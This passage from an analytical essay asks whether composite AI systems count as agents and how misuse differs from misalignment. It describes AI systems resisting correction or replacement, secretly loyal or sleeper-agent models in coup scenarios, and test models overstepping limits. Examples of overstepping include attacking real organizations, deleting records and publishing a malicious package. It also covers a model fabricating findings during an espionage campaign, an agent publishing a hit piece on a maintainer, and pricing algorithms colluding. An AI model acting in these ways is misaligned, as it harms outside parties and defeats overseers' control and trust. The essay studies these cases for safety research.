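Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe is very good at stopping water, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably change its prices.

Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

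0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it heads left the chance is 0.30. Now swap the probabilities for the cheese, and let the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials. A mouse that is after the cheese will start heading left. It will also head left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way. An experimenter who sees both changes has good evidence about what the mouse is after, and doesn't need to look inside its head.

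The same method suggests testing whether we can use one objective to predict what the furniture company's system will do in new circumstances. Suppose a new tariff doubles the price of imported timber. If the forecaster receives the news, it will forecast better results for plans that use local timber, and the company will change suppliers. If the government later offers a large subsidy for metal furniture, the company will start making it. Nobody wrote instructions for either case, but we can predict both responses by assuming that the system will do what raises earnings, if a panel would approve. A system that followed a fixed sequence of steps would keep buying the same timber.

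The test can give a different answer if the forecaster is out of date. Suppose its developers have stopped training it and it receives no current news. The company then keeps importing timber until someone retrains the forecaster. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone has altered a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will not adapt. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. A test of a composite system should therefore include the people and programs that retrain and replace its parts.

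It also matters whether the system compensates when a part fails. This system can repair its means of pursuing its objective much better than it can repair the objective itself. If the service that arranges loans stops working, every plan that depends on it gets a lower forecast, so the plan writer has a reason to find another lender. But if the forecaster begins to overestimate the profits from garden chairs, nothing in the original design corrects it, and the company fills its warehouses with chairs.

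The composite system might defend the objective, though. Suppose the engineers announce that they will soon replace the forecaster with one that predicts employment. If the current forecaster has a good enough model of the company's decision-making, it will predict that earnings will fall after the change. A plan that delays the engineers will then get a high forecast. The system would have a standard reason to resist correction, although the forecaster has no stake in staying in use. Whether the plan goes ahead would depend on the reviewer, and on whether the human judges it imitates would see anything wrong with the plan.

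The remaining test is whether the objective persists when the parts are replaced. A firm can go on pursuing profit after every founder and employee has left. Similarly, the owners of the automated company could replace the plan writer, reviewer and dispatcher, and even switch to another supplier's forecaster, without changing the objective, as long as the new parts do the same jobs. The objective would change only if they altered what the forecaster predicts, what the reviewer approves or how the rule uses the answers. It therefore depends more on the arrangement than on any particular model. Retiring a model that behaved badly may achieve little if its replacement does the same job.

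### Two agents or one

The automated chief executive closely resembles a standard design in machine learning, the actor-critic system, to which Kenton and colleagues apply their method. The actor chooses an action. The critic predicts the reward that each possible action would bring. In their model, the actor's score is the critic's prediction *Y* for the chosen action, and the critic's score is

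*W* = −(*R* − *Y*)²,

where *R* is the actual reward. The critic gets its best possible score, zero, whenever its prediction is exactly right. If the reward is 2, a prediction of 2 earns it 0 and a prediction of 5 earns it −9. A low reward that it predicts correctly is therefore as good for the critic as a high one. The actor, meanwhile, responds only to the predictions. If the actions start to have different effects on the world, the critic adapts to the change, and the actor adapts only because the critic's advice has changed.

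Neither the actor nor the critic alone aims at a high reward, but together they seek one. Kenton and colleagues found that the method detects two agents when the model includes all the details. When the model omits the exchange between the critic and the actor, and keeps only the actions, their effects and the reward, the method detects one agent with an incentive to influence both the world and the reward. Both descriptions are accurate. Kenton and colleagues also warn about a plausible-looking diagram that treats only the critic as an agent. Anyone analysing the system's incentives from it would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world.

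This is good support for the reply to Drexler, because it shows formally how assessing components separately can miss an aim of the whole. It also shows that the number of agents depends partly on the chosen level of description. For safety, it makes sense to choose a level that includes the outcomes people are worried about. If the worry is that a company will drive out its competitors, the analysis has to cover the company's actions and their effect on the market, not just the forecaster's accuracy.

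The method has a weakness when applied to groups, because it assumes that separate agents have separate objectives. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a person and a robot that share an objective, it merged them into a single agent, which they regard as a mistake. Two rescue teams may both want to find the same lost child without forming one agent. If they have no contact, neither will search the valley that the other has had to abandon. The test of compensation helps here because it depends on whether the parts respond to one another, not just on whether they share a goal.

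### Where the reply falls short

A combination of services can be a real agent and still have a small objective. Suppose the owners of the furniture company ask the same four components for the most profitable use of an empty warehouse this winter, with a budget of $200,000, and tell them to ignore everything after March. The combined system would predictably pursue that aim, work around broken services and continue if its plan writer were replaced. It would pass the tests for a single agent for a few months, but most ways of gaining power would cost too much or bring results too late to be worth trying.

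Carlsmith's example is more worrying because the objective is *long-term* earnings. Joining the components made it possible to pursue that objective, but the company set the long horizon when it chose what the forecaster should predict. The reply therefore shows that dividing the work is not enough to prevent agency. It does not undermine Drexler's advice to keep tasks bounded, provided that the limits apply to the whole system's plans as well as to each service's working time.

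Agency also doesn't imply misalignment. In Carlsmith's terms, behaviour is misaligned only if it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives. If an AI system tries to make money on the stock market but loses money because it misjudged a share price, the loss is unintended, but the objective was fine. The automated chief executive may be an agent that does what its owners want, by means they would approve of.

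Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to separate faulty objectives from other faults, and composite systems make them harder to separate. When the forecaster overestimates the profits from garden chairs, the company as a whole has made a mistake about the facts. But the plan writer works for high forecasts, so for the plan writer the error is part of the goal. A more capable plan writer will find more of the plans that the forecaster overrates. It may also find descriptions that make the judges more likely to approve a plan without making the plan any more ethical. Such a system could depart from its owners' intentions without any component acquiring a secret aim.

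Still, the owners have some advantages they would lack with a single opaque agent. They can read what the forecaster is supposed to predict, examine the plan before the dispatcher receives it, and replace the reviewer without retraining everything else. Ngo accepted that, if both kinds of superintelligence existed, systems of services would be significantly less likely than unified agents to cause an existential catastrophe. He still thought technical researchers should concentrate on unified agents, because he expected that someone would eventually build them and that they would overtake the services. He was less confident of this recommendation than of his other claims.

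All of these advantages depend on the owners wanting to use them. If the furniture company's owners remove the reviewer because they want to fix prices, the system that carries out the scheme is a harmful agent, but it is not misaligned, because it does what they intended.

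## The view that people can supply the goals and the strategy

The owners who want to fix prices supply little more than the harmful intention. Some writers on AI risk argue that people could also make the plans and work out how useful power would be, if the machine is capable enough. Their argument is about mixed groups of people and machines, which Carlsmith left out of his subject.

### A paperclip maximizer with an owner

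In Bostrom's well-known thought experiment, all three properties belong to a single superintelligent machine, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It works out that people might switch it off and that their bodies contain useful atoms, so it takes over the world and turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

In a second version of the example, the machine lacks two of these capabilities. It is still brilliant at production, so its owner can ask for a cheaper alloy, a faster factory or a way into a competitor's computers, and get it. But it makes no long-term plans and does not represent what a monopoly on steel would allow someone to do. The owner understands this very well. He breaks his plan into steps the machine can carry out, makes the decisions that require judgement about rivals and governments, hides the operation, and runs more copies of the machine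 as the money comes in. If he succeeds, everyone except him and perhaps a few partners will have permanently lost power.

One could object that this is a terrible dictatorship but not an existential catastrophe, because a human being remains in charge. The usual answer is that nearly everybody has permanently lost any say in the future, the same loss that Carlsmith's fifth premise describes with machines in control. That answer needs a reason to think the dictatorship would last, since dictators die and their empires tend to break up. Police and soldiers that never age or change sides might be such a reason.

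Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010, is a small real example of the same division. The worm had no goals and no knowledge of nuclear diplomacy. People spent years planning the operation and wrote their decisions into the code. But a worm does one thing, while an advanced AI system could help with research, persuasion and sabotage. Copying an AI system also costs very little, whereas every nuclear weapon needs its own uranium or plutonium.

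Another part of the argument is that a machine with one of the properties should be easier to build than a machine with all three, so a disaster directed by people could come first, before anyone has learned to control the goals of autonomous systems. This was more convincing when language models mostly answered questions. By 2026 they could plan and act for many hours without help, so the period in which machines are highly capable but unable to plan may be short, or may never come. People can also misuse a machine that plans, but they contribute less to the result.

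### Whether it matters where the agency is

One objection is that the argument only moves agency from the machine to the pair of owner and machine. If the two together have capability, planning and awareness, the pair is an agent with the whole bundle, much like the automated chief executive. It would probably pass the test Kenton and colleagues proposed, since a change in the price of steel would change what the pair did. Carlsmith's account would need only a broader definition of a system to cover the pair.

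This is correct as a point about definitions. Defenders of the argument reply that the two cases differ in practice because they require different methods of prevention, leave different traces and grow to different sizes.

The reply is mostly right about prevention. Laws, treaties and access controls already work on people, while the technical methods for keeping dangerous goals out of AI systems are still unreliable. But laws work best against criminals, and they do less to stop a government's spies because that government is unlikely to arrest them.

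It is less clear whether relying on a human strategist makes an operation easier to detect. The strategist has to send instructions, read results and pay bills, and each of these can leave a record with somebody else, while the reasoning inside a single model may leave nothing that people can interpret. But the records only help if someone is in a position to look at them, and a group that runs a downloaded model on its own computers sends nothing to the developer.

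The claim about size is that one person can direct only so many machines, whereas autonomous systems don't have that limit. This part of the reply is the easiest to test because a well-documented case now exists.

### How much one operator can direct

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed hackers using its programming tool to break into other organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. The operators got Claude to help by misrepresenting the work.

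People chose the targets. They approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, authorized the use of stolen passwords to go further, and decided which data to take and keep. Claude did almost all the work between these decisions. It looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, and kept notes so that the work could resume days later. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the total effort.

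This is close to the division in the paperclip story. The operators supplied the lasting objective and understood what the secrets were worth, while Claude supplied most of the skill. They shared the planning, because Claude also divided the work among copies of itself.

A simple formula gives the limit that human attention puts on such an operation. If people must do a fraction *f* of the work, then even an infinitely fast machine can multiply the output of each human hour by no more than

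1/*f*.

With *f* between 0.1 and 0.2, the limit is five to ten. Anthropic's examples of single stages suggest a higher figure. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. The ratios of the longest times in each example are 24 to 1 and 18 to 1. An operator who only reviewed results could have kept about twenty such jobs going at once.

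So human attention was still a loose limit, partly because the model was unreliable. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims carefully. A more reliable model would need less checking, and if *f* fell to 0.01, the limit would rise to a hundred. The limit therefore loosens as models improve, so it is a poor reason to expect human-directed systems to stay small.

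The campaign gives some support to the claim about detection. Its sustained activity eventually led to its discovery, and over the following ten days Anthropic banned accounts, warned victims and informed the authorities. There would have been no accounts to ban if a model had acted from inside its developer's own computers. However, Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and a state intelligence service can open new accounts or use another company's model. Watching components separately can also miss harm that a group does through tasks that each look safe. William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses the campaign as an example of this (Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, 2026).

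### Coups with few helpers

Rulers have never had enough time to direct everything themselves, so they delegate to people who can refuse. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may desert, strike or leak plans. This dependence spreads some power through society. A workforce of AI systems loyal to one person could remove that dependence. In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group uses advanced AI to seize control of a state.

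The people best placed to seize power with AI are those who already run powerful institutions, such as heads of state, generals and the leaders of the most advanced AI companies. A head of state could openly insist that military robots put his orders first, and his country could rush to deploy them without legal limits built in, for fear of falling behind other countries. He might not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their effect if machines could replace the people who took part.

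A plotter could also make the loyalty secret. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of its researchers with AI systems. He could tell those systems to build the next generation so that it secretly favours him, and each generation would build the next in the same way, until some of them were running an army's drones. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agent" models, which hide a behaviour until a certain signal appears. Making a loyalty survive several generations of models and an army's own tests would be much harder. It becomes more plausible if one project is so far ahead that nobody outside has the skill to inspect its work.

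The AI systems in this scenario contribute more than the one in the paperclip story. They are better than the best human experts at political and military strategy, hacking and weapons design, so the plotter may supply little more than the goal and the office he already holds. His limited attention then hardly matters, because he can leave the planning to them.

But a person who uses an AI system to seize power also has to trust it. He can't easily use people to watch the system, because most people would oppose the plan. If the system has aims of its own, he has removed many of the obstacles to its taking power for itself.

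None of this is inevitable, since rival projects may stay close to the leading one and armies may be slow to give up human soldiers. Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties, and companies could adopt usage rules that no single executive can switch off. These measures need to be in place early, because a leader who is already seizing power will try to remove them.

### Misuse and misalignment

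A coup by a plotter with obedient machines is misuse, because a person intends the harm, while a takeover by the machines for themselves, against everyone's wishes, is misalignment. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish the two by who has bad intent. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. They add a separate category, mistakes, for cases where the system does not know its action will be harmful, such as when an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

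Intent is hard to observe, especially in a machine, so it helps to ask who set the goal and whether the person in charge would endorse the means.

| | The person in charge would endorse the means | The person in charge would not endorse the means |
|---|---|---|
| **A person set the goal** | Misuse, if the result is harmful: the 2025 espionage campaign | Misalignment in how the system does its task: Anthropic's four incidents of 2026; probably the attack on a matplotlib maintainer |
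| **The system set the goal** | A person goes along with the system's harmful aim: the matplotlib attack, if the operator approved it | Misalignment in the system's own aims: the takeover Carlsmith fears; the matplotlib attack, if the agent rewrote its own instructions |

The espionage campaign is easy to place. The operators chose the goal and approved the important steps, and their approval protected nobody but themselves.

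The four incidents that Anthropic analysed in September 2026 are different. They occurred during tests of hacking skill, in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional organization's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but someone had configured the tests wrongly and left it connected. In runs that lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, the models attacked real organizations:

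- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because the names were similar. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter a security company's database.
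- An internal research model broke into strangers' accounts and stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The testers set the goal, and Anthropic found no sign that any of the models pursued a different one. Each model worked alone, unlike the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But the models used means their testers would never have accepted.

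When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, it considered them closer to operational failures, because the models had described the real internet as a simulation. That would make the incidents mistakes in the sense of Shah and colleagues. By September Anthropic had changed its mind, mostly because of experiments with Mythos 5. Researchers showed other copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one output at a time. Those copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its steps.

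The researchers also replayed the point just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that it might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it still went ahead roughly 45 percent of the time, about as often as before. An explicit statement that the computer it was contacting was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route.

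Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had acted recklessly. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Whether the model "knowingly" caused harm is therefore debatable. Shah and colleagues define "knowingly" broadly enough to cover biases a model has acquired without noticing, and by that definition the incident is misalignment. A stricter definition would place it somewhere between misalignment and a mistake, like the case of a driver who suspects the brakes are faulty and chooses not to check.

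### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The matplotlib case is harder to classify. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain this free Python library for drawing charts, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an 1,100-word attack on him. Its operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The operator's messages were usually five to ten words long, and one was "respond how you want".

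A file in plain English set out the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to champion free speech, not to be an asshole, and "Don't stand down." It contained no instruction to be malicious. The file also included an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared. The operator may have written the combative parts, or the agent may have added them later.

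In a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces in full, Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that there was no agent and a person wrote it. These are one victim's estimates, based on the timing of the activity. The agent's code, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts followed one another too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand.

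If the operator wrote the combative lines, the attack was an unapproved way of pursuing the operator's own project, but if the agent wrote them, the agent had partly set its own goal. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack, and it is hard to say when failing to stop something becomes endorsing it.

### Remedies and liability

The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters because the remedies differ. Shah and colleagues recommend addressing misuse by keeping dangerous abilities away from bad actors, through monitoring, restricted access and protection against model theft. They recommend addressing misalignment through better training and oversight, and by treating the model as an untrusted insider. Banning hostile users would not have prevented the four incidents, because the users were testers. More obedient models might have helped in those incidents,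 but greater obedience to users would have made the espionage campaign easier.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine the conflict between reducing misalignment risk and reducing misuse risk for future systems that surpass people at nearly all intellectual work. Catastrophic misuse requires a system that is at least partly aligned, because a tyrant can't carry out a plan with a system that ignores him. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make such misuse more likely. They think the conflict is avoidable, since some forms of alignment could in principle reduce one risk without raising the other. But their argument undermines the hope that solving alignment for autonomous agents would also prevent misuse.

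The wrong label can also lead to a repair that is too narrow. Disconnecting the tests from the internet would have been enough if the four incidents had been only operational failures. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test, by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 had internet access on purpose and still took unauthorized actions. Anthropic has since tightened the isolation of its tests and added evaluations for recklessness and biased reasoning. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The rate for two newer models was much lower but still high, at about 30 percent.

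Similar reasoning applies to liability. Courts generally distinguish deliberate harm from carelessness, and in many countries they can hold a manufacturer responsible for a defective product. In the espionage campaign, the hackers are the obvious wrongdoers, and the question for Anthropic would be whether its precautions were adequate. Nobody intended harm in the four incidents, so the focus is on the company and the partner that built the tests.

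MJ Rathbun's operator could be accused of carelessness no matter who wrote the file, because the operator chose to let the agent revise its own instructions and publish without review. Suing the operator would be harder, because the operator was anonymous. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

The parties also have an interest in which label is used. A developer may prefer "misuse", which puts the responsibility on the user, and a user may prefer to say that the agent acted alone.

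### Where the labels break down

Both labels compare a system's behaviour with somebody's intentions, and people's intentions conflict. In the espionage campaign, Claude did what its users wanted, which its developer had forbidden. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung begin with a rough definition of an aligned system as one that tries to do what its designers or users want. By that definition, Claude was aligned with its users and misaligned with its developer.

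Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring both misuse and misalignment against the developer's intent. That works well for outside hackers but badly for a coup by the head of the company that developed the system, because a model secretly loyal to him may be doing exactly what its developer intended. The definition would then exclude the most dangerous kind of misuse.

Some cases combine misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it escape from its developer's computers, and they suggest applying the remedies for both.

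Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes a case that mixes misalignment, misuse and accident without anyone acting out of malice. Bob is considering an AI system that plans business strategy and would make his struggling company thrive. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, they will control everything within a few hundred years and create a worthless future, but he cares much more about his company and buys one. When the systems take over, they satisfy their own values, which looks like misalignment, but Bob chose this knowingly, which looks like misuse. For the legislators who left the decision to people like Bob, it may have been an accident. Grace thinks this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, since each buyer gets a better business and the harm falls on people who had no part in the purchase.

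## The view that harm needs no common goal

The AI systems that take over in Grace's example have values of their own. Some researchers think a catastrophe could happen even without such values. They argue that people who look for a responsible agent, whether a model, a composite system or a tyrant with obedient machines, may overlook harm that comes from interactions among many systems.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

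Small examples of harm involving several AI agents already exist. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by whether the agents share goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues ran a driving test with two versions of GPT-3.5, a very old model. One was trained to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as drivers do in the United States, and the other to the left, following Indian rules. The two versions failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while versions without this training failed in 2.

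Agents with different goals are in conflict when they miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In one benchmark, language models managed a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake, where each model gained by taking more. Even the most advanced models in the test exhausted the resource in nearly half of the runs.

In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete. German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms widely in 2017. In local markets with two competitors, adoption raised the margin over the wholesale price by 28 percent, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other. No station owner needed to propose a cartel. The price-fixing scheme in the automated furniture company was a written plan that a reviewer could reject, but at the petrol stations there may have been nothing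 to review except a long series of ordinary price changes.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents may pursue their own advantage more effectively.

### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a chain of events that could lead from ordinary competition to human extinction.

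Critch's scenario starts with software that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers discover that it can direct staff without them, and companies that keep human managers fall behind, so the others automate too. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Once this network, which Critch calls the production web, includes mines, builders, utilities and robot factories, it can supply everything it needs. One member company develops software that does engineering work, including improving the management software. Within a few years, nearly all the human workers have left with generous payments.

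People are pleased at first, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. That makes the companies hard to challenge in court, since competition law looks for harm to consumers. The companies also stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so regulators lose the records they would need to follow what the companies are doing. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, none of which their machines need.

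Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies and the rest have to follow. The ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result no matter which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the group keeps going and the straggler catches up.

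Compensating for a lost member was also one of the signs that the furniture company's system was a single agent. Critch accepts that these processes could be called agents, but he thinks doing so would cause too much confusion to be worthwhile. They also differ in practice, because the automated chief executive can predict what a regulator will do and choose a plan that avoids it, while competition eliminates companies that produce too slowly without predicting anything. For this reason Critch recommends both reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and giving each AI system a strong aversion to harming people. He admits that nobody has worked out what a tolerable level would be.

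In Critch's story, however, the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training, so each company is already misaligned to some degree. A company whose software reliably served its shareholders could join the same network, produce just as efficiently, and pay the profits to people. Competition alone doesn't explain why it would use up their oxygen. The story therefore works only if the companies are misaligned or people lose control of obedient ones for some other reason.

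### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these institutions need people to function. People steer them deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy, but the institutions' need for human work is a less visible and possibly larger influence. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken, even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks.

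In the economy, wages connect production to human wants. About 60 percent of US output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumers' spending accounts for about 70 percent of it. Suppose that output grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60 percent to 6 percent. Total wages are unchanged, since

0.06 × 10 = 0.60 × 1,

so workers seem no poorer. But everyone and everything else in the economy, which used to receive two-thirds as much as they did, now receives nearly sixteen times as much. Workers would lose most auctions for land or energy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if the price of such resources rises until people can't afford necessities.

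Human shareholders would still receive some of the new wealth, but Kulveit and colleagues mention one reason to doubt that this would protect them. England's landed aristocracy owned a great deal when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Those entrepreneurs were human, however, so the comparison is less frightening than it sounds.

Besides soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, states have needed taxpayers and skilled workers, which gave them a reason to educate their citizens and share power with them. Governments that live on oil revenue are often less responsive to their citizens, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be too. Norway is a counterexample, since it was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but Norwegians still work and pay taxes. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, said in an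 interview with 80,000 Hours that he expected many citizens who live on a state income to become something like full-time activists, because lobbying for a bigger payment would be their only way to get ahead.

The argument about culture is more speculative. An ideology that destroys its followers usually disappears with them, which has limited how harmful ideologies can be. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could keep such an ideology going without human followers. A harmless precedent is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company.

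Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these institutions would correct one another. For example, they argue that if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state just as it stopped depending on them. This would solve the economic problem by relying more on political institutions that are weakening for the same reason.

### A general intelligence made of many traders

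Tomašev and colleagues describe a patchwork in which general ability first appears in a network of specialists. This network could fit either side of the debate. If it is tightly organized, like a fully automated company, the arguments about unified agents apply. But it might instead be a market in which agents follow their own incentives and share information through prices. Such a market could do things that no member can, without having any objective of its own.

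Tomašev and colleagues think that shared standards, which let agents find one another and exchange work, may affect how soon such a network forms as much as improvements in individual skill do. The network's ability could grow slowly or jump when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks. Part of their case is out of date, because they wrote when most models failed at software tasks that take a person three hours. Single models can now do much more, so the case depends more on cost.

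The proposed remedy is to regulate the market in which the agents trade, and to add safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring and external laws. Every agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on high-stakes work, it would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent overseer found malice or negligence. Agents would also pay fees for the burdens they impose on others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with text 95 percent redundant with its existing contents would pay a high fee, because the added text would make everyone's searches slower and less accurate.

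Circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or stop trading after warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group hoarding computing power. The exact thresholds would be secret, since agents would otherwise learn to stay just below them. Barriers between parts of the market could also separate some abilities, so that an agent that runs code could not directly call one with access to sensitive data. Tomašev and colleagues, like Drexler, think visible transactions may be easier to govern than the hidden reasoning of a single powerful system.

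The paper acknowledges several difficulties. The market is valuable only if it affects the outside world, and every channel to the outside could leak. Human reviewers may not be able to keep up. Safer agents cost more to run, so careless ones may undercut them. Whoever controls the central infrastructure could also abuse it.

A more basic problem is that someone has to build this market before the agents start trading elsewhere. *Virtual Agent Economies* classifies agent economies by whether people design them or they arise spontaneously, and by whether they are sealed off from the wider economy or open to it. It treats the open, spontaneous kind as the default. Fees and bonds would do little in such an economy if a company could move its agents to a market that didn't require them, much as Critch's companies move to countries with looser rules.

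### Whether people would notice and stop it

Carlsmith gives a good reason to worry less about this kind of harm. A system that does not seek power can do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it won't try to keep that power when people intervene. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it became existential. In 2011, for example, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. The error was obvious, and nothing in either program would have stopped its owner from resetting the price.

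Harm is harder to notice when the results look good. In Critch's story, the early signs of trouble are cheap houses and rising output. Agreement between systems can also mislead. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that many agents with a shared weakness may all confidently make the same mistake, which to a supervisor will look like several independent checks agreeing. The error then goes unflagged even though nothing has hidden it.

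Containing the problem requires cooperation between competitors. A company that slows down loses customers, and a country that slows down may lose industry or military strength, so each may continue even if all of them would prefer to stop.

The last obstacle is people's dependence on the system. In the version of Critch's story where the banks adapt, some people ask their governments to shut the production web down, but the governments find that this would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. There may also be no faulty component to recall. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, and concludes that much of the work of managing it would have to happen later, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

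This reply explains why correction might be delayed better than it explains why correction would never come. The tobacco industry influenced governments and public opinion for decades, but many countries did eventually tax and restrict smoking. For correction never to come, people would also have to lose the means of achieving it, such as strikes, votes that matter and officials who can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues include this step, and note that past institutions which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they still relied on people. Carlsmith similarly grants in a footnote that human abilities and values constrain today's corporations in ways that would not apply to fully non-human ones.

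Critch's stories also contain more resistance than his general argument needs. The companies' facilities are "well-defended", and in a faster version automated organizations give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. These look a lot like attempts to keep power. If the disaster depends on them, it is partly the kind of disaster Carlsmith writes about.

Another weakness of the gradual accounts, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes, is that they assume AI will progress without interruption while people are gradually disempowered. But the companies that develop AI need customers, electricity and political permission, at least at first. A depression or a popular revolt might interrupt progress while people still had enough influence to change course.

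However, Carlsmith treats competition as an open problem, and in a 2025 talk considered whether good values might lose in the long run to values that favour growth and power for their own sake, even if technical alignment succeeds.

### Observations that would favour each side

Carlsmith's objection would gain support if people regularly reversed profitable uses of AI once the harm became clear. A good test would be whether a country could require human approval for major business decisions for years without losing its industries to less careful rivals. His case would also be stronger if regulators who found algorithms colluding could bring prices back down at a modest cost.

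The view that harm needs no common goal would gain support if officials identified a harm and wanted to end it, but left it in place because hospitals, food supplies or the army depended on the system responsible. This evidence would be especially good if the AI systems had done nothing to defend themselves. A series of countries abandoning safety rules that each had wanted to keep would also support the view.

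Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of output separately from labour's and capital's, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Increases in these measures would show that people were doing less, but not that they had lost the ability to intervene. A long period of good pay would not show that the danger had passed, because in Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse shortly before it is complete.

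Evidence for the patchwork hypothesis would be groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, in many fields, especially if the same agents keep working together. If one affordable model can do everything such a group can, general ability has not come from the network, although the models may still compete or collude.

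## Whether software around a model can make it an agent

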